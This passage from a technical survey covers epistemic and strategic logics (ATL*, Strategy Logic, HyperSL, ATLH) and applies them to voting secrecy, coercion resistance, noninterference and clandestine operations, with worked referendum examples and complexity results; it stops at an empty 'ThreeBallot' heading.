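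The row for s0 shows why the formula does not simply require secrecy from the start. Before she votes, V_A is false, and the coercer knows this because he sees that she has not voted. The formula ⟨⟨v⟩⟩G secret is therefore false at s0, although she has not yet done anything she might want to hide. For the same reason, ⟨⟨c⟩⟩F (K_c V_A ∨ K_c ¬V_A) is true at s0, but this does not show that he can find out how she votes. A correct formula has to be about what he knows once she has voted.

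### Receipts and coercion

Election researchers distinguish two properties. A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove how they voted. It is coercion-resistant if a voter can vote as she likes while appearing to obey a coercer. Tabatabaei, Jamroga and Ryan, in *Expressing Receipt-Freeness and Coercion-Resistance in Logics of Strategic Ability* (2016), took nine informal definitions of these properties from seven papers and translated them into ATL*. Some became claims that a strategy exists and others became claims that none does. Write voted_i for "the voter has voted for candidate i". The main formulas, which must hold for every voter and all different candidates i and j, are:

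- **The voter cannot prove her vote:** ¬⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (voted_i ∧ K_c voted_i).
- **She cannot prove it even with the coercer's help:** ¬⟨⟨c,v⟩⟩F (voted_i ∧ K_c voted_i).
- **She can disobey without his ever finding out:** ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (voted_i ∧ G ¬K_c ¬voted_j), where j is the candidate he demanded.
- **She can deceive him:** ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F (voted_i ∧ B_c voted_j), where B_c means "the coercer believes".

Deception needs an operator for belief because nobody can know something false. Tabatabaei and colleagues give B_c the same truth clause as K_c but allow a different relation between states. The relation must be serial (every state has a link to some state), symmetric (links run both ways) and Euclidean (if a state has links to two states, those two have links to each other). These conditions rule out false beliefs. Each state x has a link to some state y, and by symmetry y has a link back to x. Applying the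 Euclidean condition to y's link to x, taken twice, links x to itself. So the coercer always considers the actual state possible, and everything he believes is true. The standard logic of belief requires the relation to be transitive instead of symmetric, which allows false beliefs.

The formulas also disagree about which systems are safe. Consider four systems in which the voter must vote for or against a proposal:

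| System | She can hide her vote | He cannot make sure that he learns it | They cannot make sure of it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees her vote or gets proof of it | yes | yes | yes |
| There is one other voter, and officials publish the totals | no | yes | yes |
| She can show the coercer a receipt or refuse | yes | yes | no |
| The coercer watches her vote | no | no | no |

With published totals, the voter cannot be sure of hiding her vote, because the other voter may vote the same way and a result of two to nil reveals both votes. But the two may also vote differently, so the coercer cannot be sure of learning her vote, even if she helps him. A coalition may therefore be unable to prevent an outcome that the other agents cannot guarantee. The same holds for larger elections with published totals if the vote could be unanimous, so a definition that requires a sure way of hiding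 the vote rejects all such elections. The formula about disobeying is based on a definition by Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, which measures how well the coercer can tell obedience from disobedience. An unlikely unanimous result would have little effect on such a measure.

In the system with a receipt, the voter can hide her vote by refusing to show the receipt, but the coercer can punish her for refusing. The definition based on undetected disobedience accepts this system, although the threat works. The definition based on cooperation rejects it, because she could prove her vote if she gave in. A specification of a voting system therefore needs both the cooperation formula and one about what the voter can hide.

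Tabatabaei (2016), in *Games and Strategies in Analysis of Security Properties*, argues that the cooperation formula may reject a system that should count as receipt-free. Suppose that every voter can pick a receipt for either candidate, however she voted, so that a receipt proves nothing. The voter and the coercer still have a joint strategy, "vote for A and take the receipt for A", under which the receipt always matches the vote. Tabatabaei argues that the coercer then knows how she voted. This holds only if the coercer may assume that she keeps to the agreement. On the standard definition of knowledge, he does not know, because a state in which she voted for B and took the receipt for A looks the same to him, even though it cannot arise under the agreed strategy.

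Tabatabaei and colleagues also cover two attacks in which the coercer does not ask for a particular vote. In one, forced abstention, he tells the voter not to vote. The formula ¬⟨⟨c,v⟩⟩G (¬voted ∧ K_c ¬voted), where "voted" means that she has voted for anyone, rules this out. The formula is false in Tabatabaei and Jamroga's referendum because she can stay in s0 forever and he can see that she is there. That referendum therefore resists a coercer who demands a particular vote but not one who demands abstention.

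In a randomisation attack, the coercer makes the voter vote at random. In the voting system Prêt à Voter, each paper ballot lists the candidates in a random order, so the coercer can do this by telling her to cross the first box, and he may be able to check that she obeyed. She can still vote for her candidate by having ballots audited and replaced until she gets one with that candidate at the top, which is tedious if there are many candidates.

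### A coercer who forgets

All these formulas depend on how the model represents the coercer's memory. Suppose he looks over the voter's shoulder as she votes, and the model then moves to a state that records her vote but not what he saw. The path is s0, t1, u1, u1, ... if she votes for A, and s0, t2, u2, u2, ... if she votes against A. He can tell t1 from t2 but not u1 from u2.

| Moment | State if she votes for A | Does he know her vote, judging by the present state? | Does he know it if he remembers what he saw? |
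|---|---|---|---|
| she votes | t1 | yes | yes |
| afterwards | u1 | no | yes |

If knowledge depends only on the present state, the stronger secrecy formula is true, because from u1 onwards the coercer never knows how she voted. With perfect recall, he can tell the histories s0 t1 u1 and s0 t2 u2 apart because he saw different things at the second step. He therefore knows her vote from then on, and the formula is false. The second answer is the right one, because a real coercer would remember what he saw even if the model leaves out his memory.

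Requiring secrecy from the moment the voter casts her vote, with G (Voted → secret), would catch this leak without perfect recall, but it would miss leaks that combine observations made at different times. In an election with randomly ordered ballots, the coercer might see her blank ballot and later see only which box she crossed. Either observation alone leaves every candidate possible, but together they reveal her vote. Without perfect recall, the formula misses this leak because the present state never gives him both observations.

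Tabatabaei and Jamroga assume that the states record whatever the agents remember. Linking u1 and u2 is then an error in the model, and the formula gives the right answer once the modeller removes the link. The alternative is to define knowledge over histories, as Tabatabaei does for systems without a common clock. There, an agent remembers the sequence of its different observations but cannot count the steps that passed while nothing seemed to change.

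### Secrecy and getting work done

Computer security has an older and stricter standard of secrecy, noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It divides a system's users into high users, who handle confidential information, and low users, who should learn nothing about it. The high users do not interfere with the low users if deleting all the high users' actions from any sequence of actions leaves the low users' observations unchanged. Noninterference is hard to guarantee in practice because most useful systems leak some information.

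*Strategic Noninterference*, by Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2015), relaxes the standard by considering only what can happen while the high users follow a suitable strategy. In the version in Tabatabaei's thesis, the high users need a strategy that satisfies two conditions:

1. Every path that can occur under the strategy achieves the high users' goal.
2. For every sequence of actions that can occur under the strategy, deleting the high users' sensitive actions leaves the low users' observations unchanged.

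Without the first condition, the high users could often avoid leaks by doing almost nothing.

In Tabatabaei's example, a centre collects medical data from hospitals and answers queries from the public. While it loads new data, it replies "out of service", and a user may work out from the time of the interruption which hospital sent the data. If the centre must load data at once and answer queries all day, it has no strategy for keeping this secret. But if it may load data up to 24 hours late and has to answer queries for only 22 hours a day, it can close for an hour every day and load everything then. Users see the same interruption whether or not new data has arrived. The formal model records only whether the service is on or off, and leaves out the answers to queries, which could also reveal that the data has changed.

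Secrecy of this kind may depend on whether the low users know the strategy. If the strategy allows a harmless action only after a sensitive one, anybody who knows this and sees the harmless action can infer the sensitive one. Tabatabaei therefore defines a stronger version for strategies that the low users know, in which the sequence left after the deletion must itself be possible under the strategy. He proves that the two versions are equivalent when the high users want to hide all their actions, assuming that every user can take every action in every state.

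### Whether a harmless leak matters

In *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016), Jamroga and Tabatabaei argue that a leak matters only if it helps an attacker do harm. Some banks identify customers on the phone by asking for their mother's maiden name. If a customer mentions this name online, an attacker can impersonate her, change the phone number for password recovery, reset her password and take her money. If she mentions her grandmother's maiden name instead, he can't do this. Both leaks reveal one family name, so the information alone doesn't explain why only one is dangerous.

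The test compares the real system with an ideal version. An algorithm constructs the ideal version by merging the low users' observations just enough to achieve noninterference. The real system is effectively secure against an attacker with a given goal unless he can achieve that goal in the real system but not in the ideal one. In the bank example, if the customer reveals her mother's maiden name, the attacker has a guaranteed way to get the money in the real system but not in the ideal one. If she reveals her grandmother's maiden name, he has no guaranteed way in either. The test helps a designer who cannot close every leak decide which ones to close first.

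But the test counts only attacks that are certain to succeed. Suppose a safe has a code of twenty binary digits, allows one attempt, and leaks nineteen of them. The burglar's chance of opening it rises to one half, but he still has no strategy that is sure to work, so the leak counts as harmless under the test.

The modeller must also define harm, which means listing everything an attacker might want instead of deciding which facts are sensitive. The example in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* shows how easily something can be left out. If the grandmother is the mother's mother, her maiden name answers the security question for the mother's bank account, and Jamroga and Tabatabaei concede that the "harmless" leak can hurt someone else. The customer's own bank might also change its security question later, and she cannot make the leaked name secret again.

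Finally, people may object to others knowing their vote or medical history even if nobody uses the information. A modeller can list the attacker's knowledge as a harm, but then the leak matters for its own sake, which is the view that Jamroga and Tabatabaei wanted to replace.

### Hiding the action itself

In the referendum, the voter hides how she voted but not that she voted. In *Shhh! The Logic of Clandestine Operations*, Naumov and Orejola (2023) study actions that nobody else notices. They borrow the US Department of Defense's distinction between covert operations, which conceal who carried them out, and clandestine operations, which conceal that they took place.

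One example is the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962, the Soviet Union and Cuba secretly placed nuclear missiles on the island, and the United States could not tell the situation before from the situation after. An American spy plane then flew over Cuba, and in the model neither the Cubans nor the Soviets notice the flight. The photographs would have shown whether there were missiles, so the Americans could make sure they learned this by an action that was itself secret.

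In earlier models, all agents act at once in every step, so everyone knows that something has happened. Naumov and Orejola let one coalition act at a time and require that nobody outside it can tell the state before an operation from the state after it. They write □_C φ for "coalition C knows a clandestine operation that achieves φ". The members pool their knowledge, and the clause is:

- □_C φ is true at q if **there is** an operation by some non-empty part of C such that, **for every** state that C cannot tell from q and every state r to which the operation may lead from there, φ is true at r and at every state that C cannot tell from r.

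The last requirement means that C knows afterwards that φ is true. It also keeps φ true until a member of C takes part in another operation, because no other operation changes what the members of C can see. The know-how operator H_C, combined with knowledge, can express that C knows how to achieve φ and will know that it has done so, but not that the other agents notice no change.

An unnoticed operation does not change what outsiders know, and this limits what a coalition C can do in secret. If an outsider knows that C does not know φ, then C has no clandestine operation that achieves φ. If it had one, C would know φ afterwards. But the outsider cannot tell the state after the operation from the state before it, so it would still know that C does not know φ. This is impossible, because whatever is known is true.

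The same reasoning explains the most distinctive law of the logic, which concerns informants. Suppose a crew can secretly land a cargo in a certain bay, and an informant who stays at home knows that nobody watches that bay, but the crew does not. The landing cannot change what the informant knows, so the bay will still be unwatched afterwards. So before the landing, the crew and the informant together know how to get the cargo into an unwatched bay. The general law also covers adversaries, who share nothing with the coalition. An operation they do not notice leaves their knowledge unchanged as well, so the crew and the informant can rely on that knowledge if they know what it is. Naumov and Orejola prove that this law and seven simpler axioms yield every formula that is true in all their models.

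## Knowing the other agents' strategies

Suppose the voter in the referendum follows the strategy "vote for proposal A, then do nothing". The coercer sees that she has voted but not how, so the histories s0 s1 and s0 s2 look the same to him and he does not know her vote. But if he knows her strategy, he can rule out s0 s2, in which she votes against A, so he knows that she voted for A.

Maubert and Murano (2018) name these two readings of "knows" in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*. Let h be the actual history and let σ_b be the strategy of agent b.

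- **Uninformed reading:** K_a φ is true at h if φ is true at every history that looks the same as h to a.
- **Informed reading:** K_a φ is true at h if φ is true at every history that looks the same as h to a **and in which b follows σ_b**.

The logics of the previous sections use the uninformed reading, as did every extension of ATL with knowledge that Maubert and Murano knew of. Research on distributed synthesis, which aims to automatically construct a program for each part of a system, implicitly uses the informed reading. The informed reading fits partners who can tell each other their plans in advance, while the uninformed reading fits the components of a computer network, which often receive only their own programs.

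Whether agents know each other's strategies affects which epistemic goals a coalition can achieve. Suppose Alice can see whether the police are watching a house, and Bob can see only whether she puts a flowerpot on the left or the right of her windowsill. If Bob knows that her strategy is "left if the police are there, right if not", he can tell from the pot whether they are there. On the uninformed reading, he doesn't know her strategy and learns nothing about the police from the pot, because the rules let her put it on either side whether or not they are there. The uninformed reading therefore leaves out communication through codes and conventions.

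An agent who rules out histories never loses knowledge of a plain fact such as V_A, so a strategy that informs someone of such a fact on the uninformed reading also does so on the informed one. But secrets become harder to keep. In the referendum, the coercer can only do nothing, so the voter's strategy determines the whole path, and she can hide nothing from a coercer who knows it. Her vote can stay secret only if her strategy depends on something he cannot see. Suppose the model has two initial states that the coercer cannot tell apart, and the voter prefers A in only one of them. He may then know that her strategy is "vote for what you prefer" and still not know her vote.

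The uninformed reading suits a voter who decides in private, while the informed reading is safer for a published procedure, such as the medical data centre's daily hour of closure.

### Strategy Logic

The ATL operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ states that a strategy exists, but the rest of the formula cannot refer to that strategy. Strategy Logic (SL), which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced and Mogavero and colleagues developed further, gives strategies names. It adds two constructions to the temporal operators:

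- ∃x and ∀x mean "there is a strategy x" and "for every strategy x".
- (a, x) means that agent a follows strategy x. This is a binding.

Once every agent has a strategy, only one path is possible from a given state, and the temporal part of the formula concerns that path. The ATL formula ⟨⟨v⟩⟩F Voted, "the voter can make sure that she eventually votes", becomes

```
∃x ∀y (v,x)(c,y) F Voted
```

This means that there is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, Voted eventually becomes true if the voter follows x and the coercer follows y. In general, the translation has one "there is" for each coalition member, followed by one "for every" for each other agent. The dual ⟦v⟧F Voted, "the voter cannot avoid voting", becomes ∀x ∃y (v,x)(c,y) F Voted. The two translations differ in the order of their quantifiers.

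Such translations use only one binding for each agent. Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano, in *Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications*, note that the one-goal fragment of SL is already strictly more expressive than ATL*. The full logic can also use the same strategy in several bindings, which makes it possible to express a Nash equilibrium. This is a choice of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent would do better by changing only its own. In the repeated game of matching pennies, where player 1 wants the coins to match at least once and player 2 wants them never to match, the formula is

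```
∃x ∃y ∀z  ( (1,z)(2,y) F match   →  (1,x)(2,y) F match  )
       ∧  ( (1,x)(2,z) G ¬match  →  (1,x)(2,y) G ¬match )
```

The first line means that if player 1 could get a match by switching from x to z while player 2 keeps to y, then player 1 already gets one with x. The second line is the same condition for player 2. The formula is false in this game because no x and y satisfy both conditions. If the coins match at some point, player 2 could have won by always picking the opposite of what x picks. If they never match, player 1 could have won by copying y.

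ATL cannot express this, because the formula has to keep y fixed while player 1 switches from x to z, and each new coalition operator in ATL selects new strategies. ATL also cannot require two agents to follow the same strategy. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) gives the example of a team of robots that should all run the same program. SL can express this requirement by binding the agents to the same variable. For instance, ∀x (1,x)(2,x) X match is true in matching pennies, since two players who follow the same strategy always put down the same side.

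Strategy Logic originally let strategies depend on the whole state, so it needs an extension to restrict agents to uniform strategies. One version attaches an observation o to each quantifier, so that ∃xᵒ means "there is a strategy x that depends only on what o reveals". *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) instead leaves the quantifiers unrestricted and states within the formula that a strategy is uniform.

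### Adding knowledge to Strategy Logic

Adding the operators K_a to SL gives SLK, a name that covers several related logics. In these logics, a formula is true or false relative to a history and an assignment, which records the strategy each agent follows. A definition of K_a must therefore specify which histories and which assignments agent a considers possible.

Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, found that earlier definitions were inconsistent about whether agents know each other's strategies. The definitions considered every history that looks the same to the agent, as the uninformed reading requires, but kept the actual assignment of strategies fixed, as if the agent knew them all. Consider a version of matching pennies in which player 1 puts down a coin, then player 2 does, and each sees only their own. Before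 the first move there is only one possible history, and the fixed assignment determines the result, so under these definitions player 1 knows whether the coins will match. Once both coins are down, a history in which player 2 chose the other side looks the same to player 1, so player 1 no longer knows whether they match.

Belardinelli and colleagues remove the inconsistency by assigning to each agent a the set of agents whose strategies a knows. K_a then ranges over all strategy assignments that agree with the actual one on those agents' strategies, and over all histories that are consistent with these assignments and look the same to a as the actual history. An agent whose set is empty is uninformed, and one whose set contains every agent is fully informed. The table shows, for each pair of strategies, whether player 1 knows if the coins match.

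| Moment | Player 1 knows neither strategy | Player 1 knows only player 2's | Player 1 knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the first move | no | no | yes |
| after both moves | no | yes | yes |

Knowing another agent's strategy can also let an agent achieve more. Suppose player 2 wants the coins to match. The strategy "heads if player 1 put down heads, tails if player 1 put down tails" always succeeds, but it is not uniform in the ordinary sense, because player 2 cannot see player 1's coin. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, however, player 2 can rule out one of these two histories without seeing the coin, so Belardinelli and colleagues count the strategy as uniform. Likewise, a guesser who knows what the hider will do can win with an opaque cup.

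The logic of Belardinelli and colleagues requires every agent to choose one strategy at the start and keep it. If agents could change strategies, the modeller would have to decide whether the others know only the current strategy or also the earlier ones, and Belardinelli and colleagues leave this question open. Some model-checking problems that are decidable on the uninformed reading become undecidable on the informed one.

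### Strategies as part of the state

A formula in the logic of Belardinelli and colleagues cannot express who knows which strategy, because the model fixes this in advance. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) lets formulas express this by including each agent's strategy in the state of the system, along with what the agent has observed. It writes σ(a) for agent a's strategy, and σ(a) can appear in a knowledge operator wherever an agent's name can.

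Distributed knowledge then expresses both readings in the same model. At s1, when the voter's strategy is "vote for A":

- K_c V_A is false, because the coercer considers s2 possible.
- D_{c,σ(v)} V_A is true, because V_A follows from what he observes together with her strategy.

An agent's own strategy works the same way. At s0, K_v X V_A is false, because nothing the voter has observed shows how she is about to vote, but D_{v,σ(v)} X V_A is true, because the operator also includes her strategy. Huang and van der Meyden's operator K_v alone therefore leaves out what an agent knows from its own strategy, which is easy to overlook when writing a specification.

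Their logic can also state that one agent knows another's strategy. A quantifier ∃x ranges over the states of the system, and e_i(x) means that component i is the same in the current state as in x. The formula is

```
∃x ( e_σ(b)(x) ∧ K_a e_σ(b)(x) )
```

The first part picks a state x in which b has the same strategy as now. The second part means that b has this strategy in every state that a considers possible.

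The same notation can express nondeducibility, a strict standard of secrecy from computer security. It requires that a low user can never rule out any local state of a high user, written G ¬∃x K_Lo ¬e_Hi(x). The referendum fails this standard even though the vote stays secret, because the coercer can see that the voter has voted and so can rule out every local state in which she has not. A specification of a voting system would have to limit the secrecy requirement to how she votes.

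### Who knows that whom knows

Sometimes an agent needs to know a strategy and also know that another agent knows it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) describes such knowledge by a set of sequences of agents, called an information perspective. If the set contains ba, then b knows a's strategy. If it contains aba, then a knows that b knows a's strategy, and so on for longer sequences. A truthful perspective that contains aba must also contain ba.

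The main example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. The players build stacks that start with a 1. Alice sees that Bob has a 1 and Carol has a 2. She could tell Bob about his 1, and he would play it. She could instead tell Carol about her 2 and rely on Bob to work out that he must have the 1 that goes under it. This move, which Hanabi players call a finesse, gets both cards played with a single hint.

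In the model, Alice's strategy is to tell Carol about the 2 if Bob has a 1, and otherwise to tell Bob that he has none. If Bob knows this strategy and sees Alice hint to Carol, he can infer that he has a 1, because otherwise Alice would have given him the hint. If he does not know the strategy, he cannot infer this, because Alice might have hinted to Carol even if he had no 1. Alice can safely use the finesse only if she knows that Bob will draw the inference.

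| Situation | Bob will know that he has a 1 | Alice knows this in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bob does not know Alice's strategy | no | no |
| Bob knows it, but Alice does not know that he does | yes | no |
| Bob knows it, and Alice knows that he does | yes | yes |

Some tasks require common knowledge of a strategy. Suppose agents a and b have the inputs 0 and 1, have exchanged them reliably, and now want to agree on one of them. Agent a picks the smaller number without announcing the choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that a's choice is common knowledge between the two exactly when a's strategy is. If the sequence ba is missing from the information perspective, b does not know the choice. If ba is present but aba is missing, a does not know that b knows it. Any other missing sequence makes the nested knowledge fail at a deeper level.

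This is consistent with Halpern and Moses's result that unreliable messengers cannot create common knowledge, because the agents in this example start with common knowledge of the strategy. The model does not represent how they got it. In practice they would have had to agree on it beforehand, for example in the same room, where each could see that the other had heard.

In this logic, an agent who does not know something may fail to know that it does not know it, contrary to the standard definition of knowledge. If b does not know a's strategy, b considers it possible that b does know it. This follows from how the definition treats missing sequences. An agent considers possible every information perspective that contains at least what it knows, including larger ones. The result is odd, because someone who has never heard a colleague's plan usually knows that they haven't heard it. When all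 strategies are common knowledge, an agent who does not know something always knows that it does not know it.

Model checking is decidable for formulas that contain only K_a and X. A formula with k nested knowledge operators depends only on sequences of at most k + 2 agents, and each X looks one step further ahead, so the algorithm needs to examine only finitely many cases. This argument does not work for common knowledge, which depends on sequences of every length, and it is not yet known whether model checking is decidable there. The language can describe what Bob knows when Alice follows a given strategy, but it has no quantifiers over strategies, so it cannot express that she has a strategy that will inform him. In a 2026 version of the paper, Sierra Miranda and Studer name the extension to Strategy Logic as future work, with first steps in preparation.

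### Knowledge as a comparison of paths

To show that the coercer does not know how the voter voted, we must compare the actual path, on which she votes for A, with another path that looks the same to him but on which she votes against A. The actual path alone is not enough, because she votes for A on it whether or not he can find out.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word hyperproperty in 2008 for a property that compares several paths of a system. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, give the example of a system with secret inputs, public inputs and public outputs. If any two paths with the same public inputs also have the same public outputs, the outputs cannot leak the secret. Knowledge is also a hyperproperty, since an agent knows ψ on path π₁ if ψ holds on every path π₂ that looks the same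 to the agent. The statement that agent i knows that agent j does not know whether ψ holds involves four paths: the actual one, any path that looks the same to i, and two more that look the same as that one to j, with ψ true on one and false on the other.

An SL formula can evaluate several paths, as the formula for a Nash equilibrium does, but it can only combine their separate truth values. It cannot state that one path reaches a goal sooner than another, or that two paths look the same at every step. *Hyper Strategy Logic*, by Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), extends SL to HyperSL, whose formulas can make such comparisons by naming the paths that result from different combinations of strategies and relating them to each other.

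In HyperSL, the uninformed and informed readings differ in the choice of variable. Let same_c mean that the coercer cannot tell the current states of π₁ and π₂ apart. In brackets, the voter's strategy comes first and the coercer's second.

```
uninformed:  ∃x ∀y ∃z (F V_A on π1  ∧  G ¬V_A on π2  ∧  G same_c) [π1: (x,y), π2: (z,y)]
informed:    ∃x ∀y    (F V_A on π1  ∧  G ¬V_A on π2  ∧  G same_c) [π1: (x,y), π2: (x,y)]
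```

The first formula means that the voter can vote for A while another of her strategies would look the same to the coercer and never produce a vote for A. It is true in the referendum, where x is "vote for A" and z is "vote against A". The second formula requires the other path to come from the strategy she actually follows. But x and y determine a single path, so π₁ and π₂ are identical and V_A cannot be true on one and false on the other.

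Uniformity also involves comparing paths, since an agent must choose the same action on any two paths that have looked the same to it so far. A HyperSL formula can therefore quantify over strategies with full information and include uniformity as a condition. In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) use this to translate the version of SL with observations on its quantifiers into HyperSL.

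They also prove the converse, which is more surprising because that version of SL describes only one path at a time. Their translation builds a larger game that runs a copy of the original for each path in the formula, all at once. Each agent in a copy sees only that copy, so its strategy cannot depend on what happens in the others. When the HyperSL formula uses the same strategy on two paths, the translation requires the strategies in the two copies to respond the same way to the same history.

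The two logics are therefore equivalent, as long as no formula about strategies occurs inside a temporal one. Model checking is undecidable for both, but because they are equivalent, methods that work for a restricted part of one may carry over to the other. The copies turn a model with n states and k paths into one with nᵏ states, so with two paths the referendum's three states become nine.

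## Partial knowledge: how much an agent learns

In the formulas so far, the coercer either knows a fact or doesn't. He may also learn something about a vote without learning all of it. Tabatabaei and Jamroga show this with a referendum on two proposals, A and B. Each of the voter's four ways of voting leads to a different state, and the rest works as in the referendum on one proposal. Two models, M₁ and M₂, differ only in which of the four states look the same to the coercer.

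| Vote on A, vote on B | Votes the coercer considers possible in M₁ | Votes he considers possible in M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes/yes, no/no | all four |
| no, no | yes/yes, no/no | all four |
| yes, no | yes/no, no/yes | all four |
| no, yes | yes/no, no/yes | all four |

In both models, the coercer never knows how she voted on A or on B. A formula that requires only this, for each of her four ways of voting, is therefore true in both. But in M₁ he knows whether her two votes were the same. If he later overhears how she voted on A, he can work out how she voted on B, whereas in M₂ he would learn only her vote on A.

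### Counting the possibilities that remain

In 1928, the engineer Ralph Hartley proposed a measure of uncertainty that depends only on the number of possible outcomes. If there are k, the uncertainty is log k. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, so one possible outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1, three give about 1.58 and four give 2. After the voter has cast her ballot, the coercer's uncertainty is 1 bit in M₁ and 2 bits in M₂.

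Tabatabaei and Jamroga build this measure into a logic called ATLH. It is ATLK, the logic of knowledge and uniform memoryless strategies, with a new operator in place of K_a. The operator compares an agent's uncertainty about a finite, non-empty set β of formulas with a number m, using <, ≤, =, ≥ or >. Its truth clause, written here for ≥, is:

- ℋ_a β ≥ m is true at state q if and only if log₂ k ≥ m, where k is the number of different combinations of truth values that the formulas in β take in the states that look like q to agent a.

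The clause counts combinations, not states, so if the coercer cannot tell which of two booths the voter used, he considers more states possible but his uncertainty about {V_A, V_B} stays the same.

The formula that separates the two models is

```
<<v>>F (Voted  and  H_c{V_A, V_B} >= 2)
```

where H_c stands for ℋ_c. It means that the voter can eventually have voted while the coercer's uncertainty about her two votes is at least 2 bits. This is true at the start of M₂ and false at the start of M₁, where his uncertainty after any vote is only 1 bit.

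The formula is much shorter than the one about knowledge, but partly because it requires secrecy only at one moment instead of from then on, and only for some vote instead of whichever one she wants to cast. The weaker requirements make no difference in M₁ and M₂.

Two laws help in choosing β and m. Adding formulas to β never lowers the uncertainty, because it can only split combinations that counted as one. The uncertainty is at most the number of formulas in β, since n formulas have at most 2ⁿ combinations.

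### Knowledge as zero uncertainty

ATLH does not need an operator for knowledge, because K_a φ is equivalent to

- φ ∧ (ℋ_a{φ} = 0).

If the uncertainty about φ is 0, then φ has the same truth value in every state that a considers possible, so a knows whether φ is true. The first part of the formula requires φ to be true. In the one-proposal referendum, the "secret" condition, that the coercer knows neither V_A nor ¬V_A, becomes ℋ_c{V_A} = 1.

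The translation in the other direction lists combinations. Two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ have four:

| Name | Combination |
|---|---|
| P | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ |
| Q | φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ |
| R | ¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂ |
| S | ¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂ |

Agent a has ruled out P exactly when K_a ¬P is true, and still considers it possible exactly when ¬K_a ¬P is true. An uncertainty of log 3 means that a has ruled out exactly one of the four. So ℋ_a{φ₁, φ₂} = log 3 is equivalent to

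```
   ( K¬P  and ¬K¬Q  and ¬K¬R  and ¬K¬S)
or (¬K¬P  and  K¬Q  and ¬K¬R  and ¬K¬S)
or (¬K¬P  and ¬K¬Q  and  K¬R  and ¬K¬S)
or (¬K¬P  and ¬K¬Q  and ¬K¬R  and  K¬S)
```

with K short for K_a. The same method works for any number of formulas and any threshold. Everything expressible in ATLH is therefore expressible in ATLK, and the reverse is true as well. ATLK can separate M₁ from M₂ too, by stating that the coercer has ruled out none of the four ways of voting.

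Model checking ATLH is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, like model checking ATL_ir. The new operator adds only polynomial work, because for each state the algorithm goes through the states that look the same to agent a and counts the different combinations it finds.

### A game that measures formulas

The translation into ATLK produces long formulas. With four formulas in β, stating that exactly eight of the sixteen combinations remain takes 12,870 alternatives of sixteen parts each. Tabatabaei and Jamroga prove that no translation avoids exponential growth. For every n, the ATLH formula ℋ_a{p₁, …, p_n} = n has length n + 1, but every equivalent ATLK formula has length at least 2ⁿ, which is more than a million for twenty facts.

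Their proof uses a formula-size game. Its single player receives two sets of models, left and right, with one state marked in each model. The task is to build a formula that is true at every marked state on the left and false at every one on the right. Each move adds one symbol:

- **A fact p** completes a position if p is true at all marked states on the left and false at all those on the right.
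- **"Not"** swaps the two sides.
- **"Or"** splits the left side into two parts, and the player must then separate each part from the whole right side.
- **K_a** replaces each marked state on the left with all the states that look the same to a, because K_a φ is true only if φ is true in all of them. On the right, the player picks one such state for each marked state, because one failure makes K_a φ false.

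The number of positions in a completed game equals the length of the formula built, so a lower bound on the number of positions is also a lower bound on the length of any such formula.

The left side starts with one model, M, in which the only agent cannot tell any states apart and nothing ever changes. M has 2ⁿ states, one for each combination of truth values of p₁, …, p_n. The marked state in every model is the one where p₁, …, p_n are all false. The right side has 2ⁿ − 1 models, each a copy of M with a different unmarked state removed. The ATLH formula is true in M, where the agent considers all 2ⁿ combinations possible, and false in every copy.

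Let N_j be the copy of M without state j. While a position has the same state marked in M on one side and in N_j on the other, no fact can complete it, because that state has the same facts in both models. The player can get past this only through a position in which the only model on M's side is M with j marked. Each removed state therefore needs its own final position, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 final positions, or 2ⁿ positions including the starting one. Coalition operators do not help, because with one agent and no change they cannot express anything that K_a cannot.

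With n = 2, the ATLK formula must state that the agent has not ruled out any of "p₁ only", "p₂ only" and "both". If the formula omitted one of the three, it would be true in one of the copies.

### Whether shorter formulas are faster to check

Tabatabaei and Jamroga conclude that checking some properties will be exponentially faster in ATLH. This does not follow from the game alone, because the game counts a repeated subformula every time it occurs, while the usual algorithm evaluates each distinct subformula once and reuses the result. In the translation with eight of sixteen combinations, K_a occurs 205,920 times, but only sixteen distinct subformulas begin with K_a.

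The lower bound still holds if we count only distinct subformulas. Since all states look the same to the agent, a formula K_a χ has the same truth value throughout a model. Any ATLK formula that separates M from N_j must contain some K_a χ that is true in one and false in the other. We can choose this K_a χ so that it contains no smaller formula of the same kind. Then χ has the same truth value in both models at every state they share, so the difference must come from state j, and χ is false at j and true everywhere else in M. Each removed state requires a different χ, so the formula has at least 2ⁿ − 1 distinct subformulas that begin with K_a.

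But these models are themselves exponentially large, so reading one takes time exponential in n. Counting combinations in M takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, while checking 2ⁿ − 1 knowledge formulas at 2ⁿ states takes about 4ⁿ. For ten facts, that is about ten thousand steps versus a million. The saving is exponential in the number of facts, but relative to the size of the model it is only the difference between nearly linear and quadratic time. The lower bound also applies only to formulas of ATLK. A program could count the combinations directly without using either logic, as the algorithm for ATLH does.

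### ThreeBallot

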